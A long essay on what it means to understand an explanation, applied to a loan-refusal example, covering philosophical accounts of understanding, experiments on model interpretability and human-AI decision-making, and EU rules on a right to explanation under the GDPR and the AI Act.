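An applicant can act on some of the causes of a refusal. But people also understand things they have no way to affect. Suppose a distant star dims by 1 per cent for a few hours every ten days because a planet passes in front of it. To a good approximation, the share of the light that the planet blocks is

(planet's radius / star's radius)²,

so this planet is a tenth as wide as the star. An astronomer can understand all this without being able to move the planet.

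Ylikoski uses control as a measure of understanding. Other things being equal, the more of a thing's behaviour people can control, the better they understand it, and with enough understanding they can repair it or build a new one. But he denies that control is the ultimate criterion, because an event may be in the past or people may have no means of intervening. They can then show their understanding by making predictions, including about imaginary situations, or by explaining the event to others. He thinks scientific understanding requires the ability to explain, since someone might predict events well without being able to say how.

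Smith's phrase "conceivable conditions" suggests a different way to handle the star example. The astronomer can't change how much the star dims, but she can decide what she would do if she could. If she wanted it to dim by 4 per cent, she would choose a planet twice as wide rather than four times as wide, which would block 16 per cent of the light, and she wouldn't bother to change the planet's colour.

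She can also make ordinary plans, such as booking a telescope for a date ten days away. But someone who had only noticed the ten-day pattern could do that too, and could plan for just as many dates. So we can't measure how well people understand why the star dims by counting the conditions in which they could make good plans, because the count ignores whether the plans use the explanation.

It is also unclear how far "conceivable" extends. We can conceive of a universe in which light travels in circles, but an astronomer who has no plans for that universe may still understand the star. Smith's definition requires only "a range" of conditions and doesn't specify which ones matter. We could borrow an answer from Woodward and consider only changes under which the explanation's generalisation still holds. But that would exclude the bank's changes to its formula, and an applicant who can cope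 with those seems to understand the refusal better than one who can't.

### Forming an intention and carrying it out

Smith's account can't require a plan to succeed, because the astronomer will never carry out hers for the planet. The loan applicant might decide to take the job at 50,000 and reapply, only for the employer to withdraw the offer. That plan was rational and used the right explanation, so its failure doesn't show that the applicant misunderstood the refusal. Someone can also succeed without knowing why the bank refused them, for example by reapplying every week until the bank happens to change its rules.

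An extreme example in *The relationship between consciousness, understanding, and rationality* involves fully paralysed patients in a vegetative state. Researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis if the answer to a question was yes, and walking around their house if it was no. Some patients' brain activity suggested that they could do this and answer accurately. Smith treats this as evidence of rational intentions, although the patients made no voluntary movements.

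Understanding is therefore different from control, which is the ability to bring about what one intends. Our applicant understands how the missed payment affected the decision but can't undo it. A bank manager who can lower the cut-off has more control over the outcome but may know less about how the formula scores people.

A rational plan can also be based on a false explanation. Suppose the bank's letter wrongly says that it refuses all tenants. An applicant who believes this might reasonably decide to buy a flat before reapplying. By Smith's definition, they still don't understand why the bank refused them, because the explanation isn't successful. In 2016 he added that people who unconsciously make up false explanations understand the content of what they believe. On this view, the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment could have understood the reasons they gave without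 understanding why they chose the stockings on the right.

### Grasping and manipulating

Smith cites several rival accounts from the years just before his own. In *No understanding without explanation* (2013), Strevens argues that to understand why something happens is to *grasp* a correct explanation of it. How far this differs from Smith's account depends on what grasping is. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping* says that we have no single, literal word for it, and identifies only three serious attempts to explain it. All three broadly explain it in terms of the inferences a person can draw. If that's right, the applicant who can only repeat a list of causes hasn't grasped the explanation, and Strevens would agree with Smith about most cases. A competing theory explains grasping by conscious experience. Hempel's worry about feelings applies to this theory too, because people in Keil's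 experiments presumably also felt that they had grasped how the devices worked.

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) starts from the observations that understanding something is related to being able to manipulate it, and that understanding is mental. He concludes that to understand a thing, people must be able to manipulate their representation of it. This account applies easily to the star, because the astronomer can swap one planet for another in her head.

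Smith's account differs by requiring a connection with intentions, and one of his own examples makes that requirement look too strong. Some people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, can state and justify the rational choice in a situation but don't make it when they face the situation themselves. Smith writes that, on the RC account, they understand the content of their own belief minimally or not at all. Wilkenfeld could say that they understand it well, provided they can still manipulate the representation. That seems more plausible, because if such a patient could correctly advise applicants on every row of the table above, most people would say that the patient understood the bank's decision. Smith could reply that giving advice also involves forming rational intentions, but then the patient's understanding wouldn't be minimal.

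Ylikoski, by contrast, would judge people by their performance alone. He allows that an internal model may be one of the causes of understanding, but thinks it a mistake to equate the two, and he notes that scientists often rely on diagrams and other aids outside the head. Suppose the bank's website has a calculator that shows the score for any application. An applicant could use it to make most of the plans in the table without learning the formula. Ylikoski could say that they understand the decision to some extent. Smith's definition implies that they don't yet understand why the bank refused, because they have no representation of an explanation. They may also overestimate what they know, since Keil suggests that the illusion arises partly because people confuse what is in their heads with what they can see in front of them.

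Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that practical understanding requires skills, so an ability alone would not be enough for him. On his account, people can learn skills, apply them to particular tasks, and have some conscious control over them.

### Whether knowledge is enough

The philosopher Kareem Khalifa doubts that we need any of these additions. In 2012 he argued that older theories of explanation could replace the leading new theories of understanding without loss. As a first approximation, he proposes that someone understands why p if and only if, for some q, they know that q explains p. More fully, they must know that the explaining facts are true, that the event happened, and how the two are correctly linked.

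In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez gives an apparent counterexample. Someone has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how. They know why the earth is warming, yet they couldn't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Páez concludes that they don't understand why it is warming.

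Khalifa could answer that this person doesn't know the link, which is that the gases trap heat. But we can also ask whether someone knows the link in the loan case. Suppose an applicant has the inputs, the formula and the cut-off, and a trustworthy clerk has told them that together these entail a refusal. If the applicant can't do arithmetic, they won't know whether an income of 45,000 would be enough for approval. Either they understand the refusal despite this, which is hard to believe, or knowing the link includes being able to work out scores. In the latter case, Khalifa's account is much closer to Smith's than it first appears.

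Khalifa could treat arithmetic as ordinary reasoning with no special connection to understanding. Newman objects to this sort of reply in *EMU and inference*, arguing that scientific understanding requires a good deal of knowledge that isn't knowledge of facts. Khalifa answers that his theory excludes such knowledge only if the best account of how people know scientific explanations also excludes it.

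Ordinary usage gives some support to Khalifa's critics. In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) concluded from four experiments that people demand a deeper explanation to say that someone *understands* than to say that someone *knows*. They argue that this is partly because people use "understand" to pick out experts worth listening to.

Someone may be able to understand something without an explanation. Peter Lipton argued that an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show someone how planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even if they couldn't put the explanation into words. Khalifa replies in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* that explanation is still the ideal, and that we should judge other kinds of understanding by how closely they match what a good, correct explanation provides. Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation*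 that understanding is having an accurate and comprehensive enough model of what depends on what, with or without an explanation. Under Smith's definition, the person watching the orrery understands why the planets seem to reverse only if their mental picture counts as a representation of an explanation.

### The letter and the grandchildren

Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, argues that a correct explanation that answers many what-if questions may still fail to provide understanding. In an example he takes from David Lewis, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The person meets a partner there, and they have children and eventually grandchildren, who wouldn't exist without the letter.

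Siegel compares two explanations of why the grandchildren exist. In the first, the letter led to the job, where the person met a partner. They had children, who had children of their own. In the second, the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, Lewis admired the person's dissertation, the letter went by post, and an admirer of Lewis was on the hiring committee. Siegel claims that both let us answer the same number of what-if questions, but that only the first shows how the letter led to the grandchildren. He concludes that understanding requires seeing how events bear on an outcome, as they do in a story.

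We can also describe the difference in Smith's terms. Suppose a matchmaker knows that the letter has already arrived and wants to make sure the grandchildren will exist. With the first explanation, she can plan to introduce the couple. The second leaves out everything between the job and the grandchildren, so it gives her no idea what to do next. It would be more useful to someone who wanted to stop the letter from arriving. Both explanations may allow the same number of plans, so Smith's account needs a way to determine which plans matter most.

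### Whether people expect explanations to produce understanding

Hempel didn't think an explanation had to produce understanding in anyone, but other people may use the word differently. Waskan and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, using stories about a scientist who builds a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts. In one version, the model lets the scientist understand the cause. In another, nobody understands it yet, but a competent scientist could. In a third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to understand. People agreed more strongly that the model "constitutes an explanation" when someone had actually understood it. Later experiments found a similar pattern among scientists.

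In one of the later stories, the scientist understands the model after finding large-scale patterns in its simulations, whereas in the comparison story nobody has found such patterns yet. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo saw that people may have been responding to the patterns rather than to the understanding, so they used simpler explanations and an indirect test.

The test relies on the *side-effect effect*, which Joshua Knobe reported in 2003. In his example, a businessman approves a plan to make money after hearing that it will harm the environment, and people say that he harmed it intentionally. If the plan will help the environment instead, they say that he didn't help it intentionally. People are also more willing to say that he knew about the harm than that he knew about the benefit. Lombrozo and a colleague had suggested that breaking a norm reveals more about someone's state of mind than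 following it. If so, a similar difference in judgements about explanation would suggest that these judgements depend on what people think is going on in someone's mind.

There were three experiments:

1. The first tested judgements of understanding. It had 209 participants, who each read one of eight stories in which a vice president tells a company's chairman about a side effect of a new programme. The stories varied in whether the side effect broke a norm, whether the norm was moral or conventional, and whether the vice president described how the side effect would come about. Judgements of understanding showed the side-effect effect.
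2. The second found the same effect for judgements about whether something was an explanation.
3. In the third, the stories stated how well the speaker and the listener understood. The effect on judgements of explanation disappeared.

These results suggest that people decide whether something is an explanation partly by judging whether anyone understands it. This counts against Hempel's view as a description of how people ordinarily use the word. But it would be odd if a vice president's account of a programme became more of an explanation because the news was bad. People may be wrong about what counts as an explanation, as they are about how well they understand everyday devices.

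The argument also depends on the side-effect effect being a sign of judgements about minds. Another study found a similar effect in judgements about what *caused* an outcome, which don't seem to be about minds. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo suggest that people in that study confused causing the outcome with being to blame for it.

In his 2014 paper, Wilkenfeld went further and argued that explanations just are the things that bring about understanding in the right way and under the right circumstances. We can't simply add this to Smith's account, because Smith defines understanding why partly as having a successful explanation. Defining explanation in terms of understanding would then be circular, so one of the two needs an independent definition.

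### Whether a network can have an explanation that nobody understands

The order of definition matters in practice for large neural networks. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that people can already explain what networks do, however complex the networks are. Suppose a law and some facts entail an event. If we replace the law with a hundred smaller laws that together entail it, the explanation becomes harder to understand, but the laws and facts still entail the event. The paper makes the same argument about statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations, and concludes that added complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation.

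On this view, the printout of a billion multiplications explains the loan refusal. The bank still needs an *interpretation*, which Erasmus and colleagues define as producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original explanation, apply to one decision or many, and be exact or approximate. So engineers who choose a more accurate and complex network may give up some understanding, but they can still explain the network.

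Yunus Prasetya objected that Erasmus and Brunet's claim is false on Kitcher's unification account, and they later replied. There is good reason for his objection, since a needlessly complicated derivation may not belong to Kitcher's best set of patterns. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez thinks their defence on this point depends on their claim that Hempel's model applies to networks, which he also rejects.

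Páez argues that the view of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. If an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then of course every output has one. If an explanation is a true description that someone can give, he thinks that nobody can give one for an opaque network. He offers three main reasons:

- Even someone who could see all the weights couldn't make sense of how they relate to the original inputs.
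- Many different sets of weights can perform equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced the output.
- Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights only describes one particular network.

The first reason supports Erasmus and colleagues as much as Páez, since they already accept that networks are hard to understand. The second applies to an applicant who sees only the bank's decisions, but the bank can open the file and read the weights. The third is more serious if the weights have to serve as laws. But we could treat the weights as particular facts, as Simon did, and the rules for running any network of that design as the general part. The printout would then be closer to what Hempel wanted, though those rules still wouldn't be laws of nature.

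Even so, Páez has a point when he argues that researchers in explainable AI can't tell whether their methods work until they know what it is for someone to understand a system. He thinks people understand a system when they can use their knowledge of it successfully, for example to predict, repair, improve or cheat it. What counts as success depends on who they are and what they need. Fleisher also treats understanding as the fundamental idea in explainable AI.

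Like Erasmus and colleagues, Smith distinguishes having an explanation from understanding it, but he agrees with Páez that people must be able to use the explanation they have. Under his definition of understanding why, nobody at the bank understands the refusal from the printout, because nobody can hold a billion multiplications in mind, let alone make plans with them.

Smith and Páez may disagree about surrogate models. Páez thinks a surrogate can provide understanding even if it is false, as long as it is "true enough" for the purpose. He considers someone who blames vandals for a house fire that was caused by faulty wiring. This person clearly doesn't understand why the house burned down. But an engineer who explains a bridge's collapse with Newton's physics may well understand the collapse, although Newton's theory is strictly false. The difference seems to be that blaming vandals gets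 the cause wrong, whereas the errors in Newton's theory don't matter in practice for bridges.

Whether a surrogate is true enough can therefore vary from one applicant to the next. Suppose an applicant aged 40 scores 9 under both the bank's real formula and the simplified one, which leaves out age. Both formulas correctly imply a refusal, but the applicant turns 41 next month, which will raise the real score to 10. They would wait a month and reapply if they knew the real formula, but with only the simplified one, they might spend that month looking for a better-paid job that they don't need.

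## Whether explanations help people predict, contest and change machine decisions

If understanding a decision means being able to use an explanation to make sensible plans, we can test whether an explanation produces understanding. We give the explanation to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups can do. Researchers have done this with thousands of people, and the explanations have often helped less than expected.

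### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is not a good test, because people in Keil's experiments overrated their understanding of everyday devices. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil published the best-known of these experiments in 2002 and called the effect the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, other researchers have found the same illusion in experts and children.

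One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know what to press, not how radio waves work. A bank employee who enters loan applications all day may similarly feel that they know how the scorer works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another reason, which is that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

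A bank that asks applicants whether its refusal letter was clear will mostly find out how confident they feel. It would learn more by asking them to predict what its lending program would decide on a different application.

### Predicting what a model will do

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people two tasks using models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret. In one, people had to work out a model's output for a given input. In the other, they knew the model's original prediction and had to say what it would predict after a small change to the input. People did worse on these tasks as the number of operations needed to run the model increased.

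The loan scorer needs only seven operations: three multiplications, three additions or subtractions, and a comparison with the cut-off. Most people could probably do these with a pencil. The result is no reason to expect that showing people the calculation would help them predict what a network with a billion multiplications will do.

A short formula helps people predict what a model will do, but they may still not use the model any better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood.

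In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its floor area and its number of bathrooms. Most people also had help from a model, which multiplied some of these facts by fixed numbers and added up the results, much as the loan scorer does. The model came in four versions:

| | Uses two facts | Uses all eight facts |
|---|---|---|
| People see the multipliers | Clear, short | Clear, long |
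| People see only the predicted price | Hidden, short | Hidden, long |

Four groups in the experiment had a model and a fifth had none. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded price for every flat, so any difference in behaviour between the first four groups came from how much of the model people saw and how complicated it looked.

After practising on ten flats, people saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those with the clear, short model guessed its predictions best. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than the other groups did, although the model was more accurate than they were.

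The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. A formula like this could make that error because it adds the same amount for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat as in a large family home. People who could see the multipliers had the information they needed to notice this, but they corrected the model less than people who saw only its predictions.

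### Why seeing the formula made mistakes harder to spot

The other three experiments looked for the reason. Lowering the prices to typical American levels made little difference, so confusion over New York prices wasn't the cause. In the third experiment, people estimated each price before and after seeing the model, and those who saw the multipliers corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers almost disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that the flats were unusual.

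This suggests that people paid so much attention to the formula that they overlooked the flat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also went back to the first two experiments and found that people with the clear, long model did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and estimating prices. They hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it fits the same idea.

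The participants were members of the public who were paid a small amount to price flats, and a professional valuer might have noticed the odd flats anyway. Still, people can know how a model reaches its answer without knowing when the answer is wrong. They can use the multipliers to work out the model's price for a flat with three bathrooms, but to see that the price is too high, they also need to think about what someone would pay for the flat.

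The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found a similar result when it tested ways of explaining an algorithm's role in credit decisions. According to Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), people who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

### Making decisions with an AI

Many recent experiments involve generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly

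g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If performance follows a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with an AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without one.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
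| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 figure for that second comparison is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself.

People gained more from the AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but those experiments also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the gain. People gained more when the AI was better than they were at the task. If researchers tended to include explanations when testing a stronger AI, explanations would appear to help even if they did nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues say that differences between experiments can't establish causes and treat them as ideas for new experiments. They also found that dividing up the work was associated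 with better results on both comparisons, whereas they report a benefit from explanations only on the first.

A chatbot's explanation may also help for reasons unrelated to how the chatbot works. Suppose it advises a doctor against a drug and explains that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. That fact helps the doctor understand the patient, even if it played no part in producing the advice. But it may not help the doctor predict what the chatbot will recommend next.

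*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments on whether explanations help people who can see an AI's prediction. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and all three kinds of explanation tested made them more accurate. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped because they offered little information that people weren't already using.

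This makes sense if an explanation works by drawing attention to things people would otherwise miss. Most readers can tell whether a review is favourable without having the word "delightful" pointed out, but they may not know which words suggest that its writer never stayed at the hotel. In both experiments, the texts still contained information that people could have used to improve on the AI's prediction, by roughly 10 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other.

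People might use explanations better with practice, but few studies have given them much chance to learn. The analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) includes only ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task.

### Editing and steering a model

The engineers who build a model can do more with an explanation than its users can, because they can change the model. If a causal test shows where a network stores a piece of information, that seems like the natural place to make the change.

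In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a language model helps people change it. They used a form of patching to find which layers mattered most when the model recalled a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Then they edited the weights in various layers to make the model give a different answer. The patching results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. Edits could work well in layers where patching had found little sign of the fact.

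This is surprising only if we expect the cause of an output to be the best place to change it, and the loan program shows why it might not be. Suppose an engineer wants the program to approve the refused applicant while changing as few other decisions as possible. Replacing the missed payment with a clean record raises the score from 8 to 12, so the missed payment really is a cause of the refusal. But that test changes one run, whereas an edit to the program changes every later run. Here is what two possible edits would do:

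- If the engineer deletes the deduction for missed payments, 78 of the 264 possible applications change from refused to approved.
- If the engineer lowers the cut-off from 10 to 8, only 16 do.

The second edit serves this purpose better, although it has nothing to do with missed payments. If the engineer had instead wanted the bank to stop penalising people for missed payments, the causal test would have identified the right line of the program. A correct causal finding therefore may not show how to get the result one wants, because that also depends on what else one is willing to change.

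It is also common to control a model without any explanation of how it works. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests, among other things, ways to get a language model to bring a particular concept into its answers. One way is to find an internal feature that seems to represent the concept and increase its activity. Another is to ask for the concept in the prompt, which worked better than any of the methods that changed the model's internal values. Features from sparse autoencoders did poorly.

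Someone who writes a good prompt is much like someone who has paired their speaker. They can get what they want, but they have no explanation of why it works, so by Smith's definition they don't understand why. This is often good enough, but less so for a bank that tells its language model to ignore postcodes, because the instruction may not work completely. To find out, the bank would need to run a causal test, changing the postcode on some applications to see whether any decisions change.

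### The ten-euro phone contract

A refused applicant can object to the decision but can't edit the program or rewrite its prompt. European law gives some people a right to an explanation so that they can object.

The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency argued that its logic was a trade secret. An Austrian court decided that the agency had broken the law by not giving her enough information, and the court that had to enforce this decision asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to tell her.

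The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it.

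*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the Court's reasoning. The judges first looked at the phrase "meaningful information", whose meaning differs somewhat between the EU's languages, and decided that the different meanings complement each other. They then noted that the GDPR elsewhere requires companies to communicate in clear and plain language. Finally, they considered the information's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. People can't do this effectively if they don't know how the decision was made.

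### What the Court's standard resembles

The Court rejected both a mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step as explanations, because it didn't think either would be concise and intelligible enough. Some of the philosophers would have accepted them. The formula, together with the customer's data, would let someone deduce her score, as Hempel and Oppenheim required, and the description would be a trace of the kind Simon's account allows.

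This fits the experiments with flats, in which people who saw all eight multipliers did worst. But the Court's rule shouldn't stop a company from including a short formula. An applicant who can do arithmetic would learn more from the loan scorer's five numbers than from a vague letter about "your financial circumstances".

The remark about different data is close to Woodward's view that explanations answer what-if questions. For our applicant, the bank could list the three changes that would each have led to approval. It isn't clear how firm this part of the standard is. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, the customer must be able to understand it, but the Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release only that such information "could" be appropriate.

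What-if answers wouldn't be enough by themselves. Suppose another applicant has an income of 50,000, one missed payment and no points for postcode or age. The score should be 11, but a clerk types in two missed payments, so the program gives 7 and refuses the loan. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 60,000 would have been enough. The applicant might then spend years trying to earn more, when they only needed to point out the clerk's mistake. They would see the mistake at once if the letter listed the data the bank had used. The lawyer Thomas Helbing similarly writes in his note on the case, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the explanation has to let people check that their data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully.

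The Court is also close to Smith, because the right serves its purpose only if the customer can use what she is told. But Smith's account covers any rational plan, while the Court was mainly concerned with one, deciding whether and how to contest the decision. An applicant who accepts the refusal and just wants to know when to reapply may need different information.

### Neural networks and trade secrets

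What a bank should do is less clear if it uses a neural network. Data Protection Report notes that even the developers of such a model may not fully understand its decisions, and that the kind of explanation the Court described may be expensive to produce and only approximate.

Some explanations needn't be approximate. The bank can change one entry on the form, run the network again and report exactly what happened, even if nobody knows how the network works. It can't easily state the general principles that the network applied, since nobody wrote any. A sentence such as "missed payments count heavily against applicants" might be true of most people but false of the person reading it. Banks with neural networks may find it hard to comply if the Court's "procedure and principles" means something like the small set of rules that Kitcher wanted. Compliance is much easier if they only have to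 say which data the network used and what difference the data made in this case.

Companies can't avoid these requirements by calling their method a trade secret. They have to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she can see. The Court also held that a country's law can't generally deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court may therefore see the full formula while the customer sees only part of it, which is sensible if they need explanations for different purposes. But Data Protection Report questions whether courts and authorities have the technical expertise to judge what they receive.

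### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. People can use this right if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

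The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Since the GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, Article 86 should matter most when a person makes the decision with a machine's help. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 8, reads the rest of the file and turns the applicant down. The bank would have to explain what part the score played and the main reasons for the refusal. An explanation of the scorer alone wouldn't be enough, because the officer might have refused the loan whatever the score was.

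An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may add little in practice because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) hopes the article will do more. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case should apply to Article 86 too. BEUC wants organisations to offer explanations without being asked, and wants those explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight.

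Some of those facts wouldn't belong in a causal explanation of the decision. If a bank never properly tested its program, that may be a good reason to complain, but the program might have refused this applicant even if the bank had tested it properly. BEUC is therefore asking partly for an explanation and partly for evidence about whether the bank acted properly.

The phrase "main elements" is closest to Strevens's account, because it requires selecting what mattered rather than listing everything that happened. But Article 86 gives no method for making that selection, and as we saw with the applicant's age, even a precise procedure can leave it unclear whether a factor made a difference. The article also doesn't mention what would have happened with different data, though a court might decide that a meaningful explanation has to include this.

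### When the right applies

A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 of the AI Act. The EU has since amended the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on that date, but many of the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until 2 December 2027. The law firm COBALT's summary, *Digital omnibus on AI*, lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected by the delay.

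The amending regulation, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III for these uses. It doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on the wording alone the right seems to have applied since August 2026.

Article 86 may not be much use yet, because the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when those rules begin to apply, generally unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installed a loan scorer in 2026 and never changed it might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. If the scorer made its decisions without human involvement, refused applicants could still ask for one under the GDPR.
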